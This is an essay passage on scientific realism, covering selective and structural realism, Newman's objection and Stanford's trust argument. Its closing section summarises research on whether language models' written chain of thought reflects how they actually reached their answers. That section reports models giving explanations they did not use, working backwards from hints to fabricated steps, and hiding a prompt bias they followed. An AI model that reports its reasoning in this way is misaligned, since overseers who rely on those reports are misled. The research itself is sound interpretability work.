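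Alai replies that the weaker-claim rule does not make every hypothesis replaceable by its Ramsey sentence. The rock example gives one reason to agree. If we treat the two lines as separate posits and weaken each, we get "There is a property that every glowing rock has" and "There is a property such that every rock that has it makes the counter click." The first is true because every glowing rock is a rock, and the second because we can choose the property of making the counter click. Together they predict nothing, because without the word "radium" to connect the lines, nothing ensures that the two properties are the same.

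This rules out weakening posits to their structure one at a time, but not weakening the whole theory at once, as with the lift's load and limit. To resist weakening the whole theory, a realist has to show that its Ramsey sentence leaves out something that the theory's success gave us reason to believe.

### Newman's objection

The Ramsey sentence about the rocks leaves out a great deal, because it is equivalent to the prediction that every glowing rock makes the counter click. Suppose the prediction is true, and let X be the property of making the counter click. Then every glowing rock has X, and every rock that has X makes the counter click, so the Ramsey sentence is true. It would be true even if there were no radium or hidden property of any kind in the box.

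The same problem arises for theories that include relations among hidden things, which the toy theory does not. For example, a theory might posit three unobservable particles, a, b and c, and one relation, "heavier than", that puts them in order. A structural realist has no opinion about weight and believes only that some relation puts the three particles in order.

Logicians usually treat a relation as a list of the pairs that stand in it. Here is such a list:

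(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)

This relation puts a before b and b before c. We made it by writing down pairs, so it exists whatever the particles are like, even if they all weigh the same. With three particles there are nine possible pairs, counting a particle paired with itself. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations, and six of them put the particles in order. So if there are three particles, the claim that some relation orders them must be true, and it adds nothing to what we can observe except that there are three of them.

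The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that any collection of things can be arranged to have any structure, provided there are enough of them. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that our perceptions reveal only the structure of the physical world.

According to Frigg and Votsis's 2011 survey of the debate, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches everything observable and contains the right number of unobservable things. (A model is a way of assigning things and lists to the theory's terms that makes the theory true.) They warn that a Ramsey sentence is not true by logic alone, contrary to a common exaggeration of this result. A single model has to meet both conditions, so a theory whose predictions fail has a false Ramsey sentence. But if the predictions are right, the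 Ramsey sentence can be wrong about little besides the number of unobservable things.

The objection is very damaging to this form of structural realism. Structural realists say that Fresnel succeeded because he was right about the structure of light. But if being right about the structure amounts to being right about the observations and about how many things there are, they are explaining the success of Fresnel's predictions by saying that those predictions were right.

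Philosophers usually read Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman as conceding that he had been assuming more than structure all along. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2017) argues that the word "not" is missing from a crucial place in the letter, and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the problem. The arithmetic about the three particles is the same on either reading.

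### The price of an answer

The obvious answer is that no one had a list of pairs in mind when they spoke of a relation. David Lewis, an American philosopher, held that only some relations are natural. "Heavier than" would be natural, but our list of three pairs would not. If the Ramsey sentence means that a natural relation orders the particles, it can be false, because three particles that are alike in every respect might have no natural order.

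But then structural realists need to know which relations are natural, and Psillos argues that they can't know this without knowing more than structure. The history of science doesn't help them here, because an eighteenth-century chemist might well have counted "contains more phlogiston than" as a natural relation. Newman had considered a similar answer, with "important" in place of "natural", and thought it absurd to leave such a word unexplained.

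Joseph Melia and Saatsi suggested in 2006 that the trouble comes from using ordinary logic, which cannot express the difference between a law and a coincidence. In scientific theories, some properties go together by law. To capture this, they proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language. Frigg and Votsis think it is unclear how to justify treating these phrases as basic.

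The rock example suggests another limit. Suppose the Ramsey sentence now states that, by law, every glowing rock has some property X and every rock with X makes the counter click. If we again let X be the property of making the counter click, the second half is trivially true, and the first half becomes the claim that, by law, every glowing rock makes the counter click. That is more than an observation, but it still doesn't describe what is inside the rocks.

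Pierre Cruse responds by replacing fewer words. "Larger than" describes a relation that we can observe between two stones, and it means the same when we apply it to two molecules. Likewise, we can say in ordinary words that a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride is shaped like an octahedron. If such words stay in the Ramsey sentence, Newman's trick no longer works on them, because we cannot make a molecule octahedral by writing a list. Peter Ainsworth has shown that the trick still works on all the words that are replaced. Cruse's realist can therefore know the shapes and sizes of hidden things, but learns nothing about relations of a kind that nobody can observe. This seems an acceptable limit, since so much of physics concerns where things are and how they move, but Cruse's realist no longer believes only in structure.

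Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. He defends Russell by arguing that we perceive particular relations, such as one patch of light being brighter than another, and infer that the particular relations that caused them have the same structure. Many other relations will have that structure too, but the claim is about the ones that caused our perceptions, not just any relations that fit. This works only if relations between perceptions mirror those between their causes. It also relies on knowing that certain things cause our perceptions, and causation is not a purely mathematical relation.

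Worrall himself concedes the most, because he thinks it was a mistake to ask what each term in a theory refers to. He suggests that the mathematics of a theory, taken as a whole, may reflect reality even if its parts do not stand for separate things. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how a whole could do this if none of its parts corresponded to anything. Nearly all other self-described realists think that the main terms of a good theory do refer to something.

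### The claim that there is only structure

Poincaré and Worrall thought that things have natures we cannot know. In 1998 James Ladyman and Steven French proposed the more radical view that structure is the basic stuff of the world and there are no hidden natures. Philosophers call the older view epistemic structural realism and the newer one ontic structural realism. Stemeroff (2022) notes that structural realists may treat structure as basic or as something defined over a set of fundamental objects.

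Ainsworth has shown that Newman's result also holds for theories understood as families of mathematical models. This is a problem for the ontic view, which might seem to escape Newman because his objection needs a collection of things to arrange. French and Ladyman suggested that the problem disappears if we treat theories as such models instead of sentences, but Newman's original argument was not about sentences.

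Success like Fresnel's could not support ontic structural realism, whatever that view's merits as an interpretation of modern physics. His formulas follow equally well whether or not there is something behind the relations, so the claim that there is nothing behind them is idle by a selective realist's own standard.

### When the equations change

All this assumes that there is a surviving structure to believe in. Colin Howson and Michael Redhead have both objected that Fresnel's equations are an unusual case, because new theories seldom take over old equations intact. Worrall agrees, and says that it is enough if the old equations are a limiting case of the new ones. For example, Newton took a body's momentum to be its mass times its velocity, mv. In Einstein's special relativity it is

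mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. The Earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed the two formulas differ by only one part in 200 million. At 87% of the speed of light, Einstein's momentum is twice Newton's.

So Newton's formula was nearly right about slow bodies, which is why it worked for them. Redhead, himself a structural realist, doubts that being nearly right about the numbers is the same as being nearly right about the structure. In classical mechanics, multiplying a particle's position by its momentum gives the same result in either order. In quantum mechanics, the two results differ by a fixed quantity proportional to Planck's constant. That quantity is far too small to notice in everyday measurements, but however small it is, a theory in which order matters has a different mathematical structure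 from one in which it doesn't. A structural realist who says that the old structure approximately survived needs to explain what makes two structures close, and can't do so by pointing to close predictions, since antirealists accept those too.

A successful equation does not always survive either. Titius's rule for the distances of the planets came with no explanation, so a structural realist would have had nothing to discard, yet the rule failed for Neptune. Farr's formula for cholera deaths does not describe how cholera spreads. Structural realists can reasonably answer that these equations had too few successes to deserve much belief. But then they are relying on the quality of the evidence, as other realists do, and their rule about structure does not help them tell good equations from bad ones.

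David Papineau has proposed counting a past theory as approximately true if something in the world nearly satisfies its Ramsey sentence. This avoids arguing about whether "ether" or "caloric" referred to anything. But he admits that nothing may come close to satisfying the Ramsey sentences of most past theories.

Philosophers are still working out what the survival of structure requires. In 2009 Gerhard Schurz proved a theorem about when parts of an old theory correspond to parts of its successor, which Frigg and Votsis think might help structural realists. Stemeroff argues that the two theories must not only share mathematics but also, in some sense, use it to represent the same reality. Otherwise, as Psillos had warned, physicists may be keeping the mathematics only because it is convenient. The same equation can describe a swinging pendulum and the current in certain electrical circuits,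 for instance, even though these are different physical systems. In Fresnel's case the shared subject is easy to identify, since both theories describe the same beams of light striking the same glass. It is harder to identify when the newer theory also changes what its subject includes.

### Crediting properties instead

Psillos thinks that a thing's structure and its nature form a continuum, and that its nature is no harder to know than its structure. For example, part of what it is for a body to have mass is that it resists being pushed, and an equation describes exactly how much. Someone who knows the equation, and knows which quantity in it is the force, already knows something about the nature of mass.

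Frigg and Votsis reply that we can sharply separate what a term means from the list of things it applies to and the mathematical properties of that list. This answers Psillos, but it exposes structural realists to Newman's objection, because their claims about hidden things become nearly empty once meaning is excluded. They can avoid this by letting some meaning back in, but then they have to explain why they let in that much and no more.

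Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, avoids the choice by asking what Fresnel's derivation required. Fresnel had reasoned about moving ether molecules and compared them to colliding elastic bodies. Saatsi reconstructs the derivation for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the rays, using two much weaker assumptions:

- Light carries some quantity, Q, spread over the area it covers, and the reflected and refracted beams share this quantity between them without loss. The amount in a given area is proportional to the square of the amplitude and to the square of the refractive index.
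- The amplitude measures something about the light that has a direction, sideways to the ray. Along the surface, the incoming and reflected amplitudes add up to the refracted one.

The case of light arriving head-on shows how these assumptions work. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected one r and the refracted one t. In the glass, the same area holds 1.5², or 2.25, times as much Q for a given amplitude. But light is slower there, so in the same time it covers an area only 1/1.5 as large. The refracted beam therefore carries 2.25/1.5, or 1.5, times t². The two assumptions become

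1 = r² + 1.5t²

1 + r = t

If any light enters the glass, the only solution is r = −0.2 and t = 0.8. Squaring r gives the 4% again, without any mention of ether or electric fields.

In Fresnel's theory, Q was the energy of the moving ether, and the amplitude measured the ether's velocity. In Maxwell's theory, the energy and strength of the electric field satisfy the same two assumptions to a good approximation. Saatsi concludes that Fresnel succeeded because he correctly described some properties of light that many different kinds of thing could have. These properties are more than mathematical structure. The assumptions mention areas, a surface and a sideways direction, and those words keep their ordinary meanings, so one cannot make the assumptions true by writing a list. Worrall himself said Fresnel was right that light involves vibrations at right angles to its path, which, as Saatsi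 points out, is a claim about what happens in space, not pure mathematics.

An antirealist may object that such thin assumptions only redescribe the measurements. The objection has some force for Q, because its amount depends on intensity and refractive index, which are measurable. It is much weaker for the amplitude. The second assumption gives the right answer only because r is negative, which an intensity can never be, so the assumption concerns something besides the intensities that Fresnel could measure. The survival of the equations alone did not reveal this kind of hidden relation.

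Saatsi's reconstruction doesn't use the claim that light is a wave. On this account, Fresnel's success with reflections doesn't support that claim, even though he believed it and was right. The bright spot does support it, because the calculation behind the spot adds waves together.

It also divides Saatsi from Psillos, who agrees that Fresnel was right about some properties of light and wrong about others. Psillos also argues that when Fresnel wrote about the ether, he was referring to the electromagnetic field. Saatsi thinks we can explain the success without deciding this. If both theories ascribe the right properties to light, it doesn't matter whether we say they describe one thing or two. This seems right, and it means a selective realist need not accept Laudan's assumption that a theory whose central terms refer to nothing cannot be approximately true.

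In *Eclectic realism*, Busch (2008) objects that such general properties do not cause anything by themselves. The electric field, or whatever else has these properties, causes what happens at the surface of the glass, so he thinks Saatsi has not said what the general properties could explain. By the same reasoning, we could not say that a lift did not move because it was overloaded, since it was that day's particular load that pressed on it. Most people would accept "overloaded" as the explanation, since any other excessive load would have had the same effect. Similarly, anything that satisfied Saatsi's two assumptions would have made Fresnel's formula for this light correct. But Busch is right that someone who knows only this does not know what light is, or what in the glass makes it reflect.

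## Whether the credited parts can be identified before a theory is replaced

Saatsi published his reconstruction of Fresnel's derivation in 2005, with Maxwell's theory and a century of later physics to guide him. Someone deciding how much of present-day physics to believe has no later theory to consult. Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, argues that the selective reply is unconvincing without a test for idle posits that people can apply while a theory is still in use. He objects that hindsight makes the selective realist's results look better than they are, and also that scientists have been poor judges of which parts of their own theories they needed.

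### Whether hindsight guarantees the result

A selective realist judges which of an old theory's posits produced its successes and which were true. When the two groups match, realists take this as evidence that success comes from truth. Stanford objected in 2006 that realists use present-day science to make both judgements, counting the surviving parts of the old theory as true and looking among those same parts for the sources of its success. He concluded that a match is then "virtually guaranteed", as quoted in Psillos's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

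A historian who worked this way could vindicate almost any theory. She might notice that phlogiston chemists and modern chemists both treat burning and rusting as the same kind of process, credit the phlogiston theory's success to this shared idea, and count the case as support for realism without examining any of the theory's derivations.

Psillos replies that we can find the sources of a theory's success without knowing what replaced it. His example is Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the sun. It moves round the sun by about 574 arc-seconds a century (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree). Using Newton's law of gravity, astronomers calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 531 arc-seconds. General relativity accounts for the other 43. Einstein accepted the 531 and the premises that had produced it, which were Newton's law of attraction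 and the claim that planets disturb each other's orbits. He therefore insisted that his own theory should yield Newton's law as a limiting case. Astronomers had worked out where the 531 came from in the nineteenth century, before general relativity existed.

The cases that are awkward for realists are even better evidence that judging which parts of a theory produced its success can be independent of judging which parts survived. Kepler derived the sun's rotation from a push that doesn't exist, and Laplace derived his figure of 346 metres per second for the speed of sound from a false assumption about heat. If hindsight guaranteed that the two judgements matched, realists would have no such cases to explain. Hindsight guarantees a match only if a realist identifies the sources of success by asking what survived.

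Hindsight does help realists in a subtler way, because a later theory suggests which weaker claim to try in place of a false posit. Norton already knew quantum mechanics when he rewrote Bohr's derivation without the small orbits. But whether the weaker claim is enough for the derivation is a question of logic, so the answer was the same in 1913, when Bohr published. *The Prospective Stance in Realism* (Votsis 2011) makes this point about the ether. Fresnel and his contemporaries seem not to have noticed that their calculations never used it, but when somebody noticed makes no difference to the evidence.

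Mercury is still an easy case for Psillos. A Newtonian in 1859 would have said that a force pulls Mercury towards Venus, and general relativity has no such force. So someone could have correctly identified the equation that yields the 531 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession and still have believed too much about what that equation described.

### What scientists thought they could not do without

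Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, gives three examples of eminent scientists who considered what their theories needed and got it wrong.

Maxwell ended his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) by asking where light's energy is after it leaves one body and before it reaches the next. He answered that there must be "a medium or substance in which the energy exists", since he could make no sense of energy located at a point of empty space. Physicists now think that the energy is in the electromagnetic field, which needs no material to carry it. Maxwell meant a more ordinary kind of matter, though one could call the field a substance because it has energy and therefore mass.

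The German biologist August Weismann correctly placed the hereditary material in the nuclei of cells. In *The Germ-Plasm* (1892) he asked how the cells of one body could differ so much, and concluded that they could not all contain the same hereditary material. He argued that as an embryo grows, its cells must divide the material unequally until each has only the portion that determines its own character. He called this conclusion "inevitable". In fact, a nerve cell and a liver cell have nearly identical genes, and they differ because different genes are active in them.

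Lavoisier wrote in 1785 that one can hardly think about heat without admitting a special fluid that gets between the particles of a body and forces them apart. Physicists now explain this expansion by the motion of molecules.

Stanford draws a new pessimistic induction from these examples. The original one was about whether successful theories are true, and this one is about whether scientists can tell which parts of a theory its success depends on. If Maxwell couldn't, Stanford sees no reason to trust our judgements about present theories.

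Three examples cannot show how often scientists make this mistake, and two of these are weaker than they look. Lavoisier qualified his claim with "hardly", and in a 1783 memoir he and Laplace had described both the fluid theory and the theory that heat is motion without choosing between them. Weismann was trying to explain why cells differ, not making a novel prediction. He did make an impressive novel prediction in 1887, that the formation of eggs and sperm must include a division that halves the hereditary material, because otherwise the amount would double in every generation. That argument does not depend on how the body's other cells divide their material, so a selective realist in 1892 could have believed its premises without believing in the unequal division.

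There was also evidence against the unequal division. Weismann had pointed out that in many animals the first two cells of the embryo grow into different parts of the body. But in 1891 Hans Driesch shook apart the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could grow into a small but complete larva.

Maxwell is Stanford's best example, because the wave theory had made some of the most striking predictions in physics. Yet one of his successors, Heinrich Hertz, who first produced radio waves, saw the difference between what he believed and what the predictions used. Hertz wrote in 1892 that Maxwell's theory was simply Maxwell's system of equations, though he went on believing in the ether. Einstein declared the ether superfluous thirteen years later, a delay that Torretti (2007) tries to explain in *Getting rid of the Ether*.

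All three scientists had asked what could possibly account for the phenomena, not what their calculations used. They were wrong because they had not thought of the right answer. Stanford's examples are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who argues that nothing else could account for the phenomena, but they give little reason to doubt that people can tell what a derivation uses.

### The trust argument

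Suppose realists could explain every past success by naming a true posit behind it, but only after scientists had replaced the theory. They still could not say which parts of current science to believe. Stanford calls this the "trust" argument and concludes that realists need "prospectively applicable" criteria, which people could have applied to past theories at the time and can apply to current ones.

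The same argument counts against realists who defend old theories by claiming less for them. Some say that the word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Even if it did, its users were wrong about nearly everything except that the field plays some part in the behaviour of light. If "electron" refers in the same way, we have little reason to believe what physicists tell us about electrons. Saying that successful theories contain some truth doesn't help either. Stanford remarks that creationists divide organisms into species much as biologists do, so creationism also contains some truth.

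Kitcher compares the realist to an author who is confident of each main claim in a book but sure that it contains a mistake somewhere. Stanford answers that the main claims of the old theories were wrong, as if the author had been mistaken about the book's thesis.

He thinks that structural realists face the same difficulty. They would have to know in advance which claims are about structure, and Weismann's claim that cells receive different portions of the hereditary material looks as structural as any. Counting only equations as structure doesn't solve this. In 1897 Francis Galton proposed that parents together contribute half of a person's inheritance, grandparents a quarter, great-grandparents an eighth, and so on:

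1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

The series still describes averages in a freely breeding population. But geneticists do not think inheritance has this structure, because a child gets all its genes from its parents, and more distant ancestors contribute only through them. A structural realist in 1897 could have identified the equation that would survive and still have been wrong about what it described.

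### What Bohr could have known in 1913

Vickers argues that realists can apply his weaker-claim rule to each assumption in a derivation while the theory is still in use, and so identify at least some posits that don't deserve belief. He does not say whether they can also identify in advance the posits that do.

At the end of 1913, Bohr could have checked whether his derivation of the spectral lines needed his assumption about the electron's orbits. He could see that the frequency of each line depends only on the difference between two energies, so the step from energies to frequencies did not need the orbits.

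The Rydberg constant was harder, because its derivation used the frequency of an orbiting electron, which in 1913 could be calculated only with the older physics. But Bohr needed that frequency only for very large orbits. The helium lines come from drops between much smaller orbits, and the derivation used only the energies of those orbits. So Bohr could have found that his success gave no support to the small orbits. Vickers makes the stronger claim that Bohr could have seen that all his references to orbits were redundant.

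Vickers grants that physicists in 1913 may have found it inconceivable that an electron could have a definite energy without following a path. But Bohr could still have noticed that he had different reasons for believing in the energies and the orbits. The spectral lines supported the energies, while he inferred the small orbits from those energies, which did not logically entail them. Stanford has asked why scientists ever believed more than their successes required. Vickers answers that the extra claims seemed to follow from the claims needed for those successes. Maxwell likewise inferred a material medium from the fact that energy takes time to travel.

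Vickers thinks physicists could use the same procedure today, for example to try to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. His view has some historical support. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg took a decisive step towards quantum mechanics by giving up the electron's orbits, which nobody could observe, and working with the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit.

But Vickers goes too far in suggesting that the procedure might have led someone to predict that later physicists would abandon the orbits. Bohr also assumed that the nucleus is tiny. His derivation needed only that the nucleus attract the electron as a point charge would, which a large charged ball also does if the electron stays outside it. So by the same procedure, the helium lines did not support the assumption that the nucleus is tiny. Yet the assumption is true, and Bohr had good evidence for it from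 Ernest Rutherford's work on how atoms deflect fast particles. The procedure finds claims that a particular success does not support, but some of them will be true, and other evidence may already support them.

### Attempts to name the parts that will last

Votsis is more ambitious than Vickers. He agrees that scientists often misjudge what their theories need, and thinks realists were wrong to rely on scientists' opinions. He would instead credit a theory's equations and only as much interpretation as is needed to derive the confirmed predictions. He predicts that any more successful theory that replaces quantum mechanics will have to include, at least as an approximation, the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum systems change over time. He thinks the competing accounts of what the equation means, such as the idea that there are many worlds, deserve no credit because they have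 contributed nothing to its success so far.

The forecast could turn out to be wrong, so it meets Stanford's demand for a judgement made in advance. But an antirealist would make the same forecast. Van Fraassen expects scientists to accept a new theory only if it gives nearly the same predictions wherever the old one worked, and an equation that yields those predictions is likely to survive as an approximation. Votsis replies that even the barest reading of Fresnel's equations includes the refractive index, which depends on the speed of light in glass and cannot be perceived unaided. That goes slightly beyond what van Fraassen would believe.

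Badino (2016), in *How To Make Selective Realism More Selective (and More Realist Too)*, warns that a posit we find indispensable today may later prove dispensable, so he asks whether scientists have used it reliably in many different calculations. He discusses the observed drift in the moon's apogee, the point where it is furthest from the Earth. Newton could account for only half of this drift, and some astronomers suspected that a resisting medium or vortices in space caused the rest. In 1749 Alexis Clairaut carried the approximation one stage further and got the missing half from gravity alone. Badino stresses that mathematicians could build the law of gravity into methods of calculation that they could then improve and reuse, whereas Leonhard Euler's attempt to include a resisting medium gave equations that nobody could handle.

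This record was an excellent reason to rely on Newton's law within the solar system, but it did not show how much of the law to believe. Newtonians described gravity as a force in all those calculations, so a posit can have a long and varied record of use and still contain more than its successes support.

### Whether philosophers may be stricter than scientists

Many philosophers are naturalists in the sense that they think philosophy has no standards of evidence above those of science. This view raises an objection to any selective realism. Suppose scientists accept a posit that the selective realist calls idle. If the evidence for it is good enough by scientific standards, the selective realist is overruling the scientists. If it isn't, scientists who live up to their own standards will already have declined to believe it, and the selective realist has nothing to add.

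Scientists do not always live up to their standards, but one of those standards is close to the selective realist's. Under it, a theory's success is not enough to show that everything the theory posits exists. Fermi's theory of beta decay had been successful for about twenty years when Reines and Cowan set out to detect the neutrino. They probably would not have tried if physicists had thought the theory's success already showed that the neutrino existed.

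Alberto Cordero, in *Eight Myths about Scientific Realism*, points out that scientists have nearly always been selective. Newton took over parts of Kepler's astronomy and left the rest. The physicists who developed the kinetic theory of gases around 1860 treated molecules as structureless points but did not believe that such things existed. Cordero thinks that nineteenth-century physicists kept the ether because of the traditional metaphysical assumption that a wave must be a disturbance of something. If so, a selective realist who rejected the ether would have disagreed with their metaphysics, not their physics. Maxwell would probably not have accepted this distinction, since he thought that the need for a medium followed from what physicists knew about energy.

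The naturalist's objection succeeds against a realist who infers "nobody should believe the posit" from "this success does not support the posit". Scientists may have other evidence for the posit, as they did for the size of the nucleus. The selective realist has to look at all of it before disagreeing with them.

Cordero mainly aims to defend selective realism against critics who think it has given up too much. They say realism is worth having only if it holds that a good theory applies everywhere, is mostly right, and has central terms that refer to real things. Cordero replies that our knowledge of chairs and cats would not meet such standards of accuracy and completeness either. A realist can believe only parts of each theory and still hold that evidence justifies some conclusions about unobservable things. Even Stanford, in *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, welcomes the way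 both sides have moderated their positions.

This is a good answer to the charge that selective realism is too modest, but not to the trust argument, because a modest realist still has to know which parts to believe. Cordero agrees with Stanford that realists need criteria for identifying those parts in theories still in use. He proposes believing the parts that are indispensable to a theory's predictions and that nobody has specific reasons to doubt, but Maxwell thought the ether met both conditions.

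### How much easier it is to rule a claim out

A realist can show that a success does not support the whole of a posit by finding one weaker claim that would have been enough for that success. Showing that it does support the whole posit is harder, because the realist has to establish that no weaker claim would have been enough, including claims nobody has thought of.

The easier task was possible in all three of Stanford's examples, without any knowledge of later science:

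| | What he thought indispensable | A weaker claim he could have made | What scientists believe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | A material medium holds the energy of light on its way | The energy is somewhere on the way | The electromagnetic field holds it |
| Weismann | Different cells receive different hereditary material | Hereditary material has different effects in different cells | Different genes are active in different cells |
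| Lavoisier | A fluid forces the particles of a hot body apart | Something about heat drives the particles apart | Faster molecular motion drives them apart |

The weaker claims have lasted, but they leave out most of what the three men wanted to know. Weismann could have avoided his mistake by taking no position on how cells come to differ, but that was the question he was trying to answer.

The harder task also requires an estimate that the evidence cannot provide. Suppose that scientists have eliminated every rival to a hypothesis H that they can think of. Let U be the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of, and suppose that it would account for the evidence as well as H does. If H started with a probability of 0.3 and U with 0.01, the probability of H is now

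0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97

If U also started with a probability of 0.3, the probability of H is only 0.5. Further successes that both H and U would explain cannot change this. When Maxwell wrote that energy must have a material medium, he was in effect setting the probability of U at zero.

Stanford argued in 2006 that we have reason to set U much higher, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses him of cherry-picking his cases. Psillos replies that unknown theories are a threat only if they would differ radically from present ones, which he thinks is unlikely because theories have kept enough from their predecessors. Both replies may justify a lower figure for U, but neither provides one for a particular theory. A realist who only wants to rule a claim out doesn't need the figure.

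Vickers now takes a different approach to ruling claims in. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he recommends that we don't try to analyse the scientific evidence ourselves. He would instead count a claim as safe if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a fact, and he maintains that nobody has ever overturned such a claim. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* gives one reason for not relying on our own analysis, which is that the evidence for such a claim is usually too vast and specialised for any one person to assess.

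This is sensible advice for someone who wants to know whether to believe that viruses cause disease. But few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the twentieth century, so most claims that meet Vickers's criterion have had little time to be proved wrong. The criterion also does not require anyone to use the selective realist's method of tracing a success back to the posits that produced it.

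## Testing whether an AI's answer depended on its written reasoning

Bohr published his derivation of the helium lines, so anyone can check whether it needed the small orbits. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a derivation, but the argument in it can differ from the computation that produced the answer, which involves billions of calculations for every word. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the written steps led to it.

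### An addition done one way and described another

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happened inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit. A number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5 can only be 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

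The school method is a valid way to get 95, but the model doesn't seem to have used it, so the correct answer is not evidence that the model carried a 1.

In that example the explanation came after the answer, but a chain of thought comes before it. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and it computes each new piece from the question and everything it has written so far. The written steps can therefore affect the answer, but the model may not use them.

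Anthropic found examples of both. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 on the way, as its written steps implied. When they gave it a hint about the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead to that answer. Those steps resemble a theory adjusted to fit a known result, because they would have agreed with the hinted answer whether or not they were right.

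Checking whether an answer is correct does not show whether it depended on the written reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how far models relied on earlier text that their stated argument did not need. Across several sets of mathematical and other multi-step questions, this hidden reliance was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answers were correct.

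Looking inside the model is more informative but slow. Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation. Most researchers therefore alter the question or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. The models often then chose that letter without mentioning the pattern in their written reasoning. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. On many tasks, larger models depended on this reasoning less than smaller ones did.

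These experiments tested different properties. Turpin's showed that written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, while Lanham's tested whether the answer depended on what the reasoning did contain. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish three properties of a chain of thought:

- it is sufficient if someone could tell from it what the answer will be;
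- it is complete if it includes everything in the question that affected the answer;
- it is necessary if changing it would change the answer.

None of these implies the others. For example, a model's answer might depend on every step it wrote and also on a hint it did not mention.

Even researchers who distinguish the completeness of written reasoning from its necessity can confuse the two. Jia and colleagues compared two models in cases where a hint had changed their answers. One model acknowledged the hint in 89% of these cases and the other in 54%. On a measure of necessity, the first model depended less on its written reasoning, and they concluded that the measure was unreliable. But acknowledging a hint only shows that the reasoning is more complete. If completeness and necessity are independent, a model can acknowledge hints more often than another and still depend less on what it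 writes.

Deciding which steps deserve credit for an answer starts with identifying which ones were necessary. A written step is necessary if altering its content changes the model's answer.

### Corrupting one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting steps one at a time. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google with about nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their procedure was:

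1. Ask the model a question, and keep the question only if the model answers correctly with at least three written steps.
2. Alter one step, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after that step.
4. Make the model continue from the altered text until it reaches an answer.

In one example, a woman has five apples and buys three more, making eight. The researchers change the three to seven and the total to 12, then have the model continue from the altered reasoning. If it continues with 12, the error has propagated. If it ends up with eight, it has either ignored the change or corrected it. The model has to continue from the altered text because asking for the answer in a separate message would encourage it to solve the problem afresh.

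The questions came from three collections. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has puzzles chosen for their difficulty. The tests also included two other small models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, belongs to a family of models specially trained in reasoning.

| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Errors carried into the answer: Gemma | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
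|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama were much more likely to follow a corrupted step on questions that were hard for them. The DeepSeek model rarely followed corrupted steps at any level of difficulty, perhaps because it had learned to check its work during training.

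The comparison between collections is not quite fair, because the researchers changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted misleading sentences in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They therefore also tried misleading sentences in GSM8K. These carried through to the answer only 6.5% of the time, so the type of corruption does not explain why GSM8K answers were so robust. But it can matter a great deal. In BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems, changed numbers carried through 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for misleading sentences. The cleanest evidence comes from MMLU, where every subject had the same format and the same corruptions. The rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

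The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. Two people read a random sample of the continuations and found that errors had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the three benchmarks ranked in the same order as under the automatic labels.

Some of the corruptions test the model's suggestibility as well as whether it used the original step. One type replaces a step with a confident assertion that a wrong option is correct. This misled Gemma on 31% of the MMLU continuations, while contradicting a factual premise misled it on only 8.5%. A model may accept a confident assertion even if it never relied on the step that the assertion replaced. Contradicting a premise is a better test of whether the model relied on that premise.

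### Swapping a step inside the model

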